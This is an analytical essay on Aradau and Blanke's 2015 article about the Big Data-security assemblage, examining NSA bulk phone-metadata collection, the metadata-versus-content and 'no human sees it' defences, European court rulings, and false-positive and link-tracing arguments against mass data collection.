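# Claudia Aradau and Tobias Blanke's "The (Big) Data-security assemblage" (2015)

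## The article and its central concept

*The (Big) Data-security assemblage* (2015), by Claudia Aradau and Tobias Blanke, is a twelve-page open-access article in the journal *Big Data & Society*. It concerns the reasons intelligence agencies gave, after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures, for collecting data on whole populations. Aradau is a scholar of security in the Department of War Studies at King's College London, and Blanke then worked in the college's Department of Digital Humanities. According to the acknowledgements in their later book, *Algorithmic Reason* (2022), Aradau moved from English and French through political science to international relations, and Blanke from political philosophy through computer science to digital humanities. The article reflects this mix of backgrounds by drawing on both court filings and data-mining textbooks.

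Most critics of surveillance had written about its legal, social and political effects. Aradau and Blanke thought these critics had paid too little attention to debates among computer and information scientists, and had accepted too readily the security agencies' claim that "Big Data" was a revolution. The brackets around "Big" in the title presumably mark their doubt about that claim. They set out to test security officials' claims against the sciences those officials invoke. They also wanted to give other critics a better vocabulary for data, for relations between people and computers, and for algorithms.

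Because the agencies' methods are secret, the article relies heavily on the assumption that they are unlikely to differ widely from the state of the art in universities and companies. If that is right, a standard textbook counts as evidence about a secret agency's methods. The assumption seems a fair guess about the upper limit of what an agency can do, but it is a weaker guide to what an agency does day to day, which may be much simpler.

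### The phone records and the court case

On 5 June 2013 *The Guardian* published the first of its articles on classified documents from Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). That article described an NSA programme that gathered records of millions of phone calls, including domestic calls. The following week thirteen senators asked the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent, bipartisan agency within the executive branch, to investigate. The Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) describes in detail how the programme worked.

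Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act lets the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. Under it, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose proceedings are secret, ordered certain phone companies to send the NSA nearly all their call records every day. Each record contained the two phone numbers and the date, time and length of the call, but none of the conversation. Such data about a communication is called metadata. The NSA kept the records for up to five years. Before an analyst could search them with a given number, called the "seed", one of twenty-two designated officials had to find a reasonable, articulable suspicion that the number was associated with terrorism. The search could then reach every number in contact with the seed (one "hop"), every number in contact with those (two hops), and every number in contact with those in turn (three hops).

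The American Civil Liberties Union sued James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, over the NSA's bulk telephone metadata programme. Judge William Pauley III, in a federal district court in New York, dismissed the case in December 2013. On 7 May 2015 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit set that decision aside, holding that the programme "exceeds the scope of what Congress has authorized" (quoted in Behles, *U.S. Second Circuit Declares NSA Bulk Telephone Metadata Program Unlawful*, 2015). The judges ruled only on the statute, not on whether the programme was constitutional, and left it to the lower court to reconsider a preliminary injunction (Justia, *ACLU v. Clapper*, 2015). Aradau and Blanke took some encouragement from the judgment because the court had drawn on submissions from computer scientists. They also noted that it left much unaddressed, including officials'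 assumptions about surveillance by computers and the powers of algorithms.

Officials defended this programme, and similar work by the British agency GCHQ, on three grounds:

- Metadata is not content, so an agency that collects it does not intrude on private life.
- Computers process nearly all of the data and people look at only a tiny fraction, so most of those recorded are not under surveillance.
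- The agencies need the whole "haystack", because whatever they leave out might hold the clue to the next attack.

The article takes these in turn. What ties the three discussions together is the word "assemblage".

### What an assemblage is

Aradau and Blanke barely define the Big Data-security assemblage, though the term is in their title. They write in a subordinate clause that it "brings together heterogeneous modes of knowledge, devices, institutions and methods". Some pages later they define socio-technical assemblages in general as "an unstable and contingent collection of heterogeneous elements", and credit the French sociologist Bruno Latour.

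"Assemblage" became the usual English translation of *agencement*, a term used by the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. Manuel DeLanda, who later developed their remarks into a theory, thinks the translation conveys the finished product, a set of unlike parts, but loses the activity of putting them together. Understanding Society's *A new exposition of assemblage theory* (2016) reports this complaint, along with a definition by Deleuze and Claire Parnet in which the only unity of an assemblage is "co-functioning", meaning that its parts are one thing only because they work together.

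Literariness' *Assemblage and Assemblage Theory* (2017) sets out DeLanda's contrast between an assemblage and a system modelled on a living body. In a body, or a society imagined as one, the parts determine one another and work in harmony for the whole. The parts of an assemblage keep their own identity, and a part can leave to join another assemblage or belong to two at once.

The difference between an assemblage and a network is less clear. Latour's actor-network theory, in which objects as well as people can act, is closely related to assemblage thinking, and Müller and Schurr (2016), in *Assemblage thinking and actor network theory*, call the similarities "striking". In the everyday sense, though, a network is a map of what connects to what, like the NSA's chains of phone contacts. Anyone describing an assemblage also has to explain what sort of connection each one is and how it affects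 the things it connects. Carrigan (2025), in *The misuse of the concept of assemblage within digital social science*, criticises writers who skip this step, arguing that connecting many unlike elements does not make them a thing. He warns that treating "AI" this way turns it into a "vast and impenetrable juggernaut" that people can only submit to or reject whole.

Students of surveillance mostly know the term "assemblage" from Kevin Haggerty and Richard Ericson's 2000 article "The Surveillant Assemblage". Haggerty and Ericson wanted an alternative to the image of a single watcher, such as Orwell's Big Brother or the panopticon, a prison in which one guard can see into every cell. In their account, surveillance joins separate practices and technologies, breaks a person down into flows of data, and reassembles those flows elsewhere as a "data double". Aradau and Blanke cite neither this article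 nor Deleuze and Guattari, which is a little surprising given their title. They ask what security agencies can claim to know, whereas Haggerty and Ericson asked what surveillance makes of the person under it.

### Allen's objection and the authors' answer

Aradau and Blanke's use of "assemblage" is shaped most by *Powerful assemblages?*, a four-page paper by the geographer Allen (2011). Allen likes the concept because he thinks it can describe arrangements of power that hold together without being coherent. His example is the government of South East England, where ministries, businesses, partnerships and local agencies often pull in different directions. But he worries that the word is so easy to use that a writer can join up the obvious pieces, like flat-pack furniture, and end with a "thin description" that includes everything without explaining any of it. To avoid this, Allen argues,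 one must first specify how the different logics interact and "the content of the relationships that hold assemblages in place".

Aradau and Blanke quote that last phrase and accept the demand. They want to explain how the relation between humans and computers in data-driven security "gains content", because they think calling it "socio-technical" is not enough. They look for that content partly in history. By their account, researchers have built systems around a division of labour between humans and computers since the disappointments of artificial intelligence in the 1980s, and the agencies inherited that division. They also look for it in public controversy, so the article follows three official justifications through courts, inquiries and newspapers.

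In the interview *Technology, agency, critique* (Aradau, Hoijtink and Leese, 2019), Aradau says that "relational" is a vague word and agrees with Allen that accounts of assemblages had become too descriptive. She describes the 2015 article as an attempt at "specifying and historicizing relations", and says these relations should be specified in disputes over what Big Data is, how it works and what it means in practice.

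This answers Allen, but only partly. Controversies reveal only the relations that people choose to dispute, which leaves out many important ones. The history is also about artificial intelligence in general, so it explains how such systems tend to divide up work, but readers can only infer how the NSA did. Aradau and Blanke more or less concede this when they write that there is little existing work on how intelligence agencies became Big Data organisations.

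### The phone-records programme as a test

To judge how well the term fits the case that started the argument, one first has to decide where the assemblage stops, and the article gives no rule for that. Allen says outright that there is no blueprint. A workable rule might be to include anything that, if changed, would change which phone numbers reach an analyst.

By that rule, the phone companies belong, and so does the court that renewed its orders about every ninety days. The FBI officials who signed each application also belong, although the records went to the NSA. So do the twenty-two approving officials and the software that blocked any search beyond the third hop. The technicians belong too, though less obviously. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, they converted the companies' records into a standard format and could remove "high volume" numbers. If half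 a city called the same number, any suspect who also called it would be within two hops of all those people, so technicians who remove such a number are deciding who counts as connected to whom.

The phone records that companies sent to the NSA did not include the spoken content of calls or the location of mobile phones. The companies removed the location data beforehand at the NSA's request. A separate programme under Section 702 of the FISA Amendments Act collected the content of communications of foreigners abroad. It has its own legal basis and should be described separately.

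Machine learning is a more awkward exclusion. The NSA stated that it ran no pattern-based searches of these records, and that every search began with a specific number or other selection term. Different standards governed what analysts could do with the results, so they may have used more elaborate methods at that stage. Still, following links outward from a known number is not the statistical learning that much of the 2015 article discusses. Aradau and Blanke write of *the* Big Data-security assemblage, in the singular, and mean the NSA and GCHQ at large, so anyone who applies their account to this one programme has to check which parts carry over.

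The main advantage of the term "assemblage" over "surveillance programme", which suggests one owner with one plan, is that it draws attention to the connections between the parts. Phone companies produced the records in the course of their own business, and these were largely what a customer finds on a phone bill. The same record could serve a billing department and an intelligence agency without belonging wholly to either, much as DeLanda's theory would lead one to expect.

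The relations between the elements also changed. From late 2001 to early 2006, the NSA collected phone metadata under presidential authorisations, renewed every thirty to forty-five days. In May 2006 the surveillance court took over authorisation, in response to an application that relied heavily on a 2004 decision about internet metadata under a different provision. Apart from the court, the elements were much the same as before, but the relationship between company and agency had changed, and with it the grounds on which anyone could challenge the arrangement.

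The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found the NSA's telephone records programme unlawful under Section 215 because of defects in how its parts related to one another. The records had no connection to any specific FBI investigation when the NSA collected them, and records of everyone's calls could not all be "relevant" to an investigation. The companies had to supply new records daily, although the statute covers records a business already holds. The statute also authorises the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain them.

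The board, however, found all four by reading a statute closely, without needing the word "assemblage". The term seems useful for showing where to look, but explaining a particular tie still takes someone who knows how it works. Describing the court, the companies and the software all as "elements" can also obscure differences in power. The court could compel the companies to hand over records and forbid them to mention the order, while the companies had no comparable power over the court.

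### Flatness, and the move to the "scene"

Scholars call this problem "flatness" and have criticized the concept for it for years. In *A Critique of Surveillant Assemblage*, Abbey and Akbari (2025) direct this criticism at Haggerty and Ericson, who wrote of surveillance intensifying across all sectors of society. Abbey and Akbari argue that this makes it sound as if surveillance affects everyone equally, when its depth and scope vary enormously with race, class, gender, sexuality and disability.

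Aradau had rejected the charge in the 2019 interview that she and colleagues published. She was referring to feminist and post-colonial research on technologies such as ultrasound, which she calls deeply political, and says "there is nothing 'flat' about these assemblages". Later in the interview she proposes a more modest rule, that researchers should not take asymmetries of power as given in advance, though they may still find very large ones. Allen had said something similar about central government, arguing that its higher position does not determine in advance whose will prevails.

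Three years later she and Blanke chose a different word for their method. In *Algorithmic Reason* they work with the "scene", which they take from the philosopher Jacques Rancière. A scene is an arrangement of people, things and words that makes something visible and open to dispute; their examples include the Snowden leaks and a parliamentary inquiry into the data firm Cambridge Analytica. It has inequality built in, since even a step or a podium raises one person above another. Aradau and Blanke say that this turns analysis towards asymmetries of power, and away from the "flatness and symmetry" often associated with ideas such as assemblage. (Rocco Bellanova and Gloria González Fuster have proposed yet another replacement, "compositions".)

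The two positions do not quite contradict each other, since Aradau denied in 2019 that assemblages have to be flat, while she and Blanke observed in 2022 that people often take them to be. A writer could hold both views and simply be tired of correcting the misreading. The new method is also not much of a break, because the 2015 article already moved from one public controversy to the next, and "scene" is arguably the better name for that approach.

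The concept of a scene may miss activity that has no audience, though. Aradau and Blanke allow that a scene can be an everyday occurrence, but most of their examples have an audience. The phone-records programme ran for years without one. The surveillance court did not issue an opinion explaining why it thought the programme lawful until August 2013, more than seven years after first approving it and nearly three months after the leak. Throughout that time, the companies sent their records every day, and technicians decided which numbers to throw away.

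## Metadata and machine reading: when does surveillance begin?

Whether the companies and technicians in that arrangement were putting every caller under surveillance depends on when surveillance begins. It could begin when an agency copies a record, when a computer searches the copy, or only when an analyst reads it. Officials argued that it begins late in this sequence, both because the records were metadata rather than content and because computers handled nearly all of them without any person looking.

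### "Just metadata"

On 6 June 2013, the day after the first Snowden story, Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate's intelligence committee, said: "this is just metadata. There is no content involved." President Obama said the next day that "nobody is listening to your telephone calls", and added in January 2014 that the programme did not take callers' names either. As an argument, this runs roughly as follows:

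1. What is private about a phone call is what the speakers say.
2. The programme collects numbers, times and durations, and nothing the speakers say.
3. So collecting these records does not intrude on anyone's private life.

Aradau and Blanke put Theresa May, then British Home Secretary, in the same group. She said privacy concerns arise "at the point at which the communication is opened". But her remark is about when an intrusion happens, not which kind of data is private, so it fits the second defence at least as well.

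Seventeen computer scientists and security specialists disputed the first premise in the *Amici Curiae Brief of Experts in Computer and Data Science* (2014), which lawyers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, filed in *ACLU v. Clapper*. (*Amici curiae* are outsiders who advise a court.) They pointed out that nobody needs a transcript to interpret an hour-long call to a suicide prevention line at three in the morning. If someone calls an HIV testing service, then a doctor, then an insurance company, the order of the calls suggests a diagnosis. Sometimes the metadata reveals more than the message. When a subscriber donates to charity by text, the number identifies the cause, while the text contains at most an amount.

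Records reveal more as they accumulate. Two people who often call each other late in the evening, and then stop, have probably ended a relationship. The experts cited a study by Jonathan Mayer and Patrick Mutchler, who plausibly inferred one person's abortion, another's heart condition, a case of multiple sclerosis and the ownership of a particular brand of gun from only a few months of mobile phone metadata. They also cited the sociologist Kieran Healy, who applied fairly simple network analysis to the membership lists of seven Boston organisations from just before the American Revolution, covering 260 men, and picked out Paul Revere as a central figure. Healy already knew who Revere was, so the example is more an illustration of the method than a test of it.

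Obama's point about names was weak too. According to the EFF brief, the records included numbers that identify the subscriber and the handset, and these are enough to single out most users.

This shows that metadata can be as sensitive as content, which refutes the first premise. The inferences drawn from metadata are not necessarily reliable, since someone who rings an HIV clinic may be asking on behalf of a brother. But a wrong guess in a security file can do as much harm as a right one.

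The official position also contains some tension. Judge Claire Eagan of the surveillance court wrote that bulk metadata was "necessary" to find connections between "known and unknown" terrorist operatives. Records that can expose an unknown terrorist's associates can expose anyone's. The agency has to hold everyone's contact list to identify the handful that matter, even if the rest are trivial, as an official could argue.

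### Data, information, knowledge

Aradau and Blanke agree that metadata is revealing, but they ask why the official distinction sounded so natural. They trace it to an old model in information science, the data-information-knowledge hierarchy, often drawn as a pyramid with wisdom at the top.

In *The Knowledge Pyramid*, Frické (2019) explains the model with the example of a weather station. The temperatures it records each day are data, symbols that stand for observable properties. If someone asks for the average temperature in July and works it out from the readings, the answer is information. Knowledge, in this model, is mostly know-how, the ability to turn information into instructions. Data has no value until someone processes it to answer a question.

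According to Aradau and Blanke, officials put metadata at the bottom of this pyramid. Bulk collection then seems like stockpiling a neutral raw material, with no political importance until an analyst turns it into information. Martin Frické had already complained, in *The knowledge pyramid* (2009), that the hierarchy encourages the "mindless and meaningless collection of data" in the hope that it will one day become information. In 2019 he wrote that most people in the field consider the pyramid unsatisfactory.

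Ilkka Tuomi went further in a 1999 paper, "Data is more than knowledge", by reversing the hierarchy and putting data last. Before a phone company can store a call record, somebody has to know what counts as a call, which facts about it matter and what format they should take. The "raw" record therefore depends on a good deal of earlier knowledge.

The link Aradau and Blanke draw between the pyramid and the officials is weak. None of the officials they quote mentions the pyramid, and American officials had a much more direct source for their distinction. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) the Supreme Court had considered a pen register, a device that records the numbers dialled from a phone, and Judge Pauley treated that case as controlling when he upheld the programme in 2013. The pyramid may help explain why the public found "just metadata" reassuring, but it probably does not explain why government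 lawyers said it.

### Why "metadata is knowledge" will not do either

Aradau and Blanke also reject the obvious reply to officials, that metadata is knowledge or, as a popular slogan has it, that there is no such thing as raw data. They think this reply keeps the pyramid that ranks knowledge above data. A critic who defends the importance of metadata by calling it knowledge has accepted that only knowledge counts, and so discounts data much as the officials do. The reply also ignores how the data was made. Aradau and Blanke say the time and place of a call can be purely technical "and still be meaningful".

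Aradau and Blanke would rather study how data is "made up". The phrase adapts the philosopher Ian Hacking's "making up people", the idea that classifications help to create the kinds of people they describe. On this view, whether something counts as metadata, content or information depends largely on what machines can do with it. A call record has fixed fields in a fixed order, so a computer can sort, join and search millions of them. A recorded conversation has no such fields, so engineers have to turn it into something a computer can act on, and in doing so they decide which parts of it will exist as data.

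A 2015 report by the UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee gives the best example. Under British law at the time, a record that someone visited www.google.com was communications data, the nearest British equivalent of metadata. The full web address, including the words the person searched for, was content. The user's browser handles the whole address as one string, but lawyers drew the line between communications data and content partway along it.

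That line also doesn't separate harmless information from revealing information. The experts in the EFF brief mention the online chat page of San Francisco's suicide prevention service, whose address reveals why someone is visiting. The site's name alone, sfsuicide.org, reveals nearly as much, and the British rule would have treated it as communications data. The experts concluded that the boundary is "far murkier" than the law suggests and that a change in technical standards can move information from one side to the other.

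In 2014 the experts argued that metadata could be more revealing than conversations, partly because software still struggled to transcribe and interpret speech. Software now does both routinely, so that part of their case has dated. Aradau and Blanke's version holds up better because they never said that speech was inherently unsuitable for machines. They also note, in a footnote that has become more important since, that information scientists recognise "descriptive" metadata, such as keywords for what a phone call was about. An agency could therefore have a program tag every call by topic, delete the recordings, and say with some justification that it kept only metadata.

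Aradau and Blanke offer no guidance for a judge. Many campaign groups had asked for clearer definitions suited to digital technology, which Aradau and Blanke say is not the critical move. Still, a warrant has to specify what it covers, and knowing that engineers and lawyers made up the categories does not help anyone decide where to redraw them. The computer scientists took a more practical approach. They declined to define metadata in general and asked the court to give these particular records full legal protection.

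### "Never seen by any person"

An official can accept everything in the brief and still argue that a record reveals nothing while it sits unread in a database. Teresa Shea, the NSA's director of signals intelligence, told the court in 2013 that "the vast majority of that information is never seen by any person". Lawyers for James Clapper argued on appeal that the plaintiffs could suffer injury only if a person had reviewed records of their calls. In Britain, the Interception of Communications Commissioner, Anthony May, wrote in his annual report for 2013 that intrusion into the privacy of innocent people "would require sentient examination" of their communications. In 2015 the Intelligence and Security Committee reported that only "a tiny fraction" of what GCHQ collected was "ever seen by human eyes".

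Shea and the committee were giving a proportion, while the commissioner was giving a definition. The proportion may well be right, but nothing follows from it without the definition:

1. An agency intrudes on someone only when a person examines that individual's data.
2. Computers do nearly all the processing, and people come in at the end to examine the few records that the computers pick out.
3. So the agency intrudes only on those few.

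Aradau and Blanke challenge the second premise using the history of artificial intelligence. Researchers had hoped to build machines that reasoned as people do, using logical rules and working separately from people. Those hopes and much of the funding collapsed in the late 1980s, in what the field calls an "AI winter". Later systems were mostly statistical and designed for particular tasks, such as judging whether a document is relevant to a query.

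People build a system of this kind by assembling a large test collection, tuning the algorithm until its judgements resemble human ones, and continually checking its performance. Even methods that engineers call "unsupervised" need this attention. Topic modelling, for example, sorts documents into themes that nobody has named beforehand, but the themes can be misleadingly suggestive, so someone has to check them. Aradau and Blanke call this a division of labour between humans and computers. If security systems are built this way, people are involved from the start, not only at the end.

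They add that this holds even for deep learning, the technique behind then-recent advances in speech and image recognition. They support this by quoting Socher and Manning's (2013) definition of machine learning as the "numerical optimization of weights for human-designed representations and features", from *Deep Learning for Natural Language Processing (without Magic)*, the abstract of a conference tutorial.

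In the abstract, that sentence describes conventional machine learning, which Socher and Manning contrast with deep learning. In the next sentence, they say that deep learning explores how computers can use data to develop features and representations themselves. They later say its most attractive quality is that it can perform well without hand-designed resources or "time-intensive feature engineering", and they draw the same contrast in their slides. Aradau and Blanke quote the words accurately but use them to support a claim about deep learning that the tutorial, if anything, counts against.

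Despite this mistake, a weaker form of the broader argument still holds. People who build a deep-learning system still choose the training data, decide what the system should optimise and judge whether the output is any good. They do less to specify which features of a text or an image matter, which engineers used to do by hand, so "at every stage" is too strong. The history is also slightly wrong. The rule-based systems of the 1980s relied on people at least as heavily, because experts had to supply the rules. People were therefore already involved before the AI winter, which changed what they did.

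### Building a machine and looking at someone's data

Even if Aradau and Blanke are right that people are present throughout, it does not follow that anyone has looked at a given person's records. Engineers train, test and adjust spam filters, but few people would say that they read everyone's email. A team that tunes a search tool on a public collection of documents does not see the phone records that an agency later searches with it. Shea's statement that no person sees most of the data is compatible with every step of the history that Aradau and Blanke tell.

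Some human work does involve looking at the data. An engineer who checks a model against a sample of real intercepted messages reads those messages, even if none of the senders is a suspect. The technicians who prepared the NSA's call records also had to work on the records themselves. But such cases add a limited number of people to the "tiny fraction" rather than extending it to everyone.

The reply does establish that an agency is responsible for how its computers sort records. When a computer scans a million callers' records and flags fifty, it applies a standard that somebody chose, and that choice affects all million callers. The agency therefore cannot avoid responsibility by saying that "only a computer" did the sorting. This seems to me the sounder reading of the division of labour, though Aradau and Blanke present that division as undermining the line between computer-based and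 mass surveillance more generally.

Aradau and Blanke give surprisingly little attention to the first premise, that intrusion needs a human reader, although the defence depends mostly on it. One could reject this premise without any history of AI, because a stored record can be searched later under different rules, and people who know this may hesitate over whom they call. Judges have mostly challenged the defence on these grounds.

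In *ACLU v. Clapper*, the government argued that the ACLU had no privacy interest unless someone at the NSA had actually looked at its records. Judge Pauley held that this point concerned the merits, not standing (the right to bring a case). He ruled for the government anyway, relying on *Smith* and stressing how limited access to the records was. Aradau and Blanke write that he based his dismissal on arguments like Shea's, which overstates the role her argument played in the ruling.

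### What European courts did with the two distinctions

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with bulk communications data in two rulings of October 2020. *Privacy International v. Secretary of State for Foreign & Commonwealth Affairs* (2021), a note published by Cambridge University Press, reports that in the first the judges held that member states may not pass laws enabling providers to transmit such data to the state in bulk. On this view, the legal problem begins with transmission, before any analyst has read the data. In the second, *La Quadrature du Net*, the judges set requirements for both retaining data and analysing it automatically, which would make little sense if a machine's reading did not count. But they also accepted, for the first time, that national security could justify bulk retention.

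The European Court of Human Rights gave the most detailed answer in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a Grand Chamber judgment on Britain's bulk interception of international communications. The British government made almost exactly the "no human sees it" argument. It conceded some interference with the applicants' right to private life, but said the only meaningful interference came when officials selected communications for examination.

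The European Court of Human Rights disagreed. It divided bulk interception into four stages: collecting and initially storing the communications, searching them with "selectors" such as an email address, having analysts examine them, and keeping or sharing the results. The court held that the right to private life applies at every stage, including the mostly automated search. Merely storing data about someone's private life interferes with that right, even if the data is in coded form that only a computer can make intelligible.

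But the judges accepted part of the official argument. In their view, interference grows as the process advances. It is not particularly significant if an agency intercepts messages and immediately discards some. The need for safeguards is greatest at the end, when an analyst examines a person's communications. Surveillance therefore no longer starts when a person reads the data, though human reading still makes it more serious. Under this approach, official access to data no longer counts as "a separate and further interference", which the Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) identifies as a drawback.

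The judges were less receptive to the distinction between metadata and content. They observed that each piece of content comes with several pieces of metadata, that encryption may hide the content but not the metadata, and that metadata collected in bulk can "paint an intimate picture of a person". They were not persuaded that collecting metadata is necessarily less intrusive than collecting content, and they required the same safeguards for both. States may still have somewhat different rules for handling each.

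CR-online's *EHCR, Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* reports that the court found unanimously that Britain had violated the right to private life, though it accepted that states may run bulk interception in principle. The court identified three fundamental faults: no independent body authorised the interception, warrant applications did not list the categories of selectors, and selectors linked to a particular individual did not need prior approval.

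Two of these faults concern what people tell the computer to look for. The judges reasoned that the choice of selectors determines which communications an analyst may examine, so that choice needs control before any analyst reads anything. This is close to the better half of Aradau and Blanke's argument, though the judges reached it without any history of AI. The British and Dutch governments had objected that having to explain selectors in a warrant would seriously reduce the value of bulk interception, and the court partly accepted this by asking only for types or categories of selectors.

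The NSA's phone-records programme had two safeguards that the British system lacked. A court authorised the collection, and a designated official had to approve each seed number before an analyst could search with it. The programme still collected nearly everyone's call records, which suggests that such safeguards do more to control whose records an analyst reads than which ones an agency holds.

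## Whether more data finds more terrorists

The NSA kept call records even of people no analyst would ever look up. Officials argued that this was necessary because nobody could tell in advance whose records would matter. They compared the next plot to a needle in a haystack and said they needed the whole haystack. Robert Mueller, then director of the FBI, told Congress in June 2013 that narrower surveillance meant fewer "dots" to connect, and that a missing dot might be the one "that prevents the next Boston" (the Boston Marathon had been bombed that April). General Keith Alexander, who ran the NSA, also talked of connecting the dots. Judge Pauley accepted the argument when he upheld the phone-records programme. He wrote that with nearly every call on file, the NSA could find "gossamer contacts among suspected terrorists" in an ocean of data.

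The metaphor covers two quite different jobs. In link-tracing, an analyst starts from a known suspect and asks who has been in touch with that person. In pattern-searching, a program goes through everyone's records looking for behaviour typical of terrorists, with no suspect to start from. Pauley's phrase describes link-tracing, which is also how the NSA said it searched the phone records. Aradau and Blanke are mostly arguing against pattern-searching, and they make four replies:

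- Statistical methods learn what is common and neglect what is rare, and terrorists are rare.
- The more data an agency searches, the more innocent people it flags. (A flagged innocent is a false positive.)
- Terrorism has a heavy-tailed distribution, so averages reveal little about the extreme cases that matter.
- No algorithm beats random guessing unless somebody supplies assumptions about the data.

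Aradau and Blanke add an argument about link-tracing from Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University. The reply about false positives is the easiest to check, because it is based on a calculation.

### Two people in the same hotel

The calculation comes from *Mining of Massive Datasets*, a standard textbook by Leskovec, Rajaraman and Ullman. They introduce it with Total Information Awareness, an American programme set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to mine credit-card receipts, hotel records and travel data for signs of terrorism. Congress eventually ended the programme.

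Suppose that plotters meet in hotels from time to time, so the police look for any two people who were in the same hotel on two different days. The police have 1,000 days of records on a billion people. Everyone spends one day in 100 at a hotel, and there are 100,000 hotels with room for 100 guests each. Suppose also that there are no plotters at all, and that everyone picks days and hotels at random. The number of suspicious pairs then works out as follows:

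1. The chance that two given people both go to a hotel on a given day is 0.01 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁴. The chance that they pick the same one of 100,000 hotels is 10⁻⁴ ÷ 10⁵, or 10⁻⁹.
2. The chance that this happens on two given days is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹, or 10⁻¹⁸.
3. A billion people make about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, and 1,000 days make about 5 × 10⁵ pairs.
4. Multiplying the three numbers gives 250,000 pairs who look like plotters.

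If the list included ten real pairs of plotters, a detective who picked a pair at random would have about one chance in 25,000 of picking a real one. Leskovec and colleagues conclude that analysts should calculate how many hits chance alone would produce and, if that number is far larger than the number of real cases, expect nearly every hit to be bogus. They call this rule of thumb Bonferroni's principle.

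Aradau and Blanke conclude more broadly that the error in data mining "actually rises if more and more data is collected". The textbook's exercises, in which students change the numbers one at a time, can be used to test this. The table shows the answers and two further cases.

| What changes | Innocent pairs expected |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 250,000 |
| 2,000 days of records | 1,000,000 |
| 2 billion people, still 100,000 hotels | 1,000,000 |
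| 2 billion people, 200,000 hotels | 250,000 |
| Three shared days needed, not two | 0.08 |
| Three shared days needed, 2,000 days of records | 0.7 |

More days produce more false positives. More people also do if they fill the existing hotels, but not if the number of hotels grows with them. Even when the hotels fill up, the number of innocent pairs flagged quadruples only because the total number of pairs has quadrupled. The *rate* of error stays the same, although the same number of detectives would have four times as many innocent pairs to investigate. Requiring a pair to share a hotel on one more day has a much larger effect than any of these changes, cutting a quarter of a million false pairs to almost none.

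Longer records can even help. If the plotters meet every 300 days or so, 1,000 days of records should contain three meetings, enough for the stricter test. With only 500 days of records, a police force would see one or two meetings and have to use the weaker test, which would still flag about 62,000 innocent pairs.

Another exercise in the book illustrates the same point with shopping. A hundred million people each go to the supermarket 100 times a year and buy 10 of its 1,000 products each time, which makes ten billion baskets. The police look for two people who bought exactly the same ten products. There are so many possible baskets that if people shopped at random, the chance of even one innocent match would be about one in 5,000. Leskovec and colleagues say the number of innocent people caught depends on "how narrowly you define the activities". So the hotel example counts against using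 a weak test on a large population, not against large populations as such.

Aradau and Blanke could have made a better argument from the same example. People do not choose hotels at random. Married couples, colleagues and airline crews repeatedly stay in the same hotels, and a test for three shared days, or thirty, would flag them all. A stricter test removes coincidental matches, but these people are together for a reason, and more hotel records will only confirm it. To clear them, the police need other information, such as who is married to whom. The textbook's 250,000 is therefore closer to a minimum than an estimate, and its 0.08 is far too low.

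### Following links from a suspect's number

Felten's argument is about link-tracing, so it applies more directly to what the NSA did with phone records. Aradau and Blanke report that he showed, using typical algorithms, that following fewer hops from a suspect's number gives better results.

If every number has a hundred contacts and none overlap, one hop reaches 100 numbers, two hops 10,000 and three hops a million. The links are also often trivial. According to Web Policy's *MetaPhone* (2013), a single call in five years seems to have been enough to make a hop. In a study of phone records that PBS described, T-Mobile's voicemail number alone connected about one in five participants to each other in two hops, and calls to or from Skype connected roughly one in ten. NSA technicians could remove busy numbers like these, but might well leave in a popular dentist's number.

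Felten discussed the programme's effectiveness in at least one public talk, *Technical Tradeoffs in the NSA's Mass Phone Call Program* (2014). The lecture described in io9's *This lecture is the one primer you need on NSA surveillance technology* included a worked example. In it, the NSA already thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a man called Bob is a terrorist. It then finds that he is a few hops from a known terrorist, which raises the chance to about 37 per cent. Felten thought this was not much use, because the agency either already had grounds to bring Bob in or should get a subpoena and find out something specific about him.

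The link slightly more than doubles the odds that Bob is guilty. That matters for someone already under suspicion, but it would raise a stranger's chance of being a terrorist only from one in a million to slightly over two in a million. This supports Aradau and Blanke's claim that such methods help confirm a suspicion but do little to find a new suspect. Felten also thought link-tracing was a terrible way to clear anyone, which is the more worrying defect for the people on the list.

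The number of hops determines how far an analyst searches, not how much data the agency holds. The NSA could have kept every American's records and allowed only one hop, so none of this is an argument against a big haystack. Aradau and Blanke treat the extent of the search and the size of the haystack as the same thing when they take the result about hops to show that the drive for "all data" is a myth.

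Felten (2013) had made the argument they needed in a court filing the previous autumn, the *Supplemental Declaration of Professor Edward W. Felten*. The government had told the court in *ACLU v. Clapper* that it could not trace three hops from a suspect as effectively without first building a database of everyone's calls. Felten called this "technologically incorrect", because a single court order could require the phone companies to hand over the records of everyone within three hops. That would take at most two queries to each company and, with suitable software, only seconds. At least one company had already built part of such a system.

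Felten then went through the government's examples. Officials said the programme would have revealed that Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the 11 September hijackers, was in the United States while in contact with an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen. They also said it had linked Najibullah Zazi to an associate, Adis Medunjanin. Both links were one hop from a number the government already had, so it could have asked the phone companies for those records directly.

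Companies delete old records when they no longer need them for billing, whereas the NSA kept its copies for five years. An official might fairly raise this difference in reply, but it supports a rule about how long companies keep records, not a government copy of everything.

### Rare cases and overfitting

Pattern-searching usually relies on a model trained on past examples. The model overfits when it matches those examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. A model trained on the phone records of five known plotters might treat calling a pizza shop on Tuesdays as a sign of plotting, because those five happened to do it.

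Aradau and Blanke write that statistical algorithms "tend to ignore rare data", especially when they are tightly fitted to their training data, and that statistical learning by its nature leads analysts to keep adding dimensions, or facts about each example. Adding facts about each person can increase overfitting, because each fact is another possible source of coincidences. Adding more examples usually reduces overfitting, because a coincidence like the pizza shop is unlikely to turn up across the records of five thousand plotters. Collecting everyone's phone records mostly adds examples.

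If the agencies collect data on another hundred million callers, they get a hundred million more examples of ordinary life but still have only five known plotters. Engineers can make a program give each of the five more weight, but that doesn't make them representative of all future plotters. This problem supports Aradau and Blanke's doubts about the haystack better than overfitting does.

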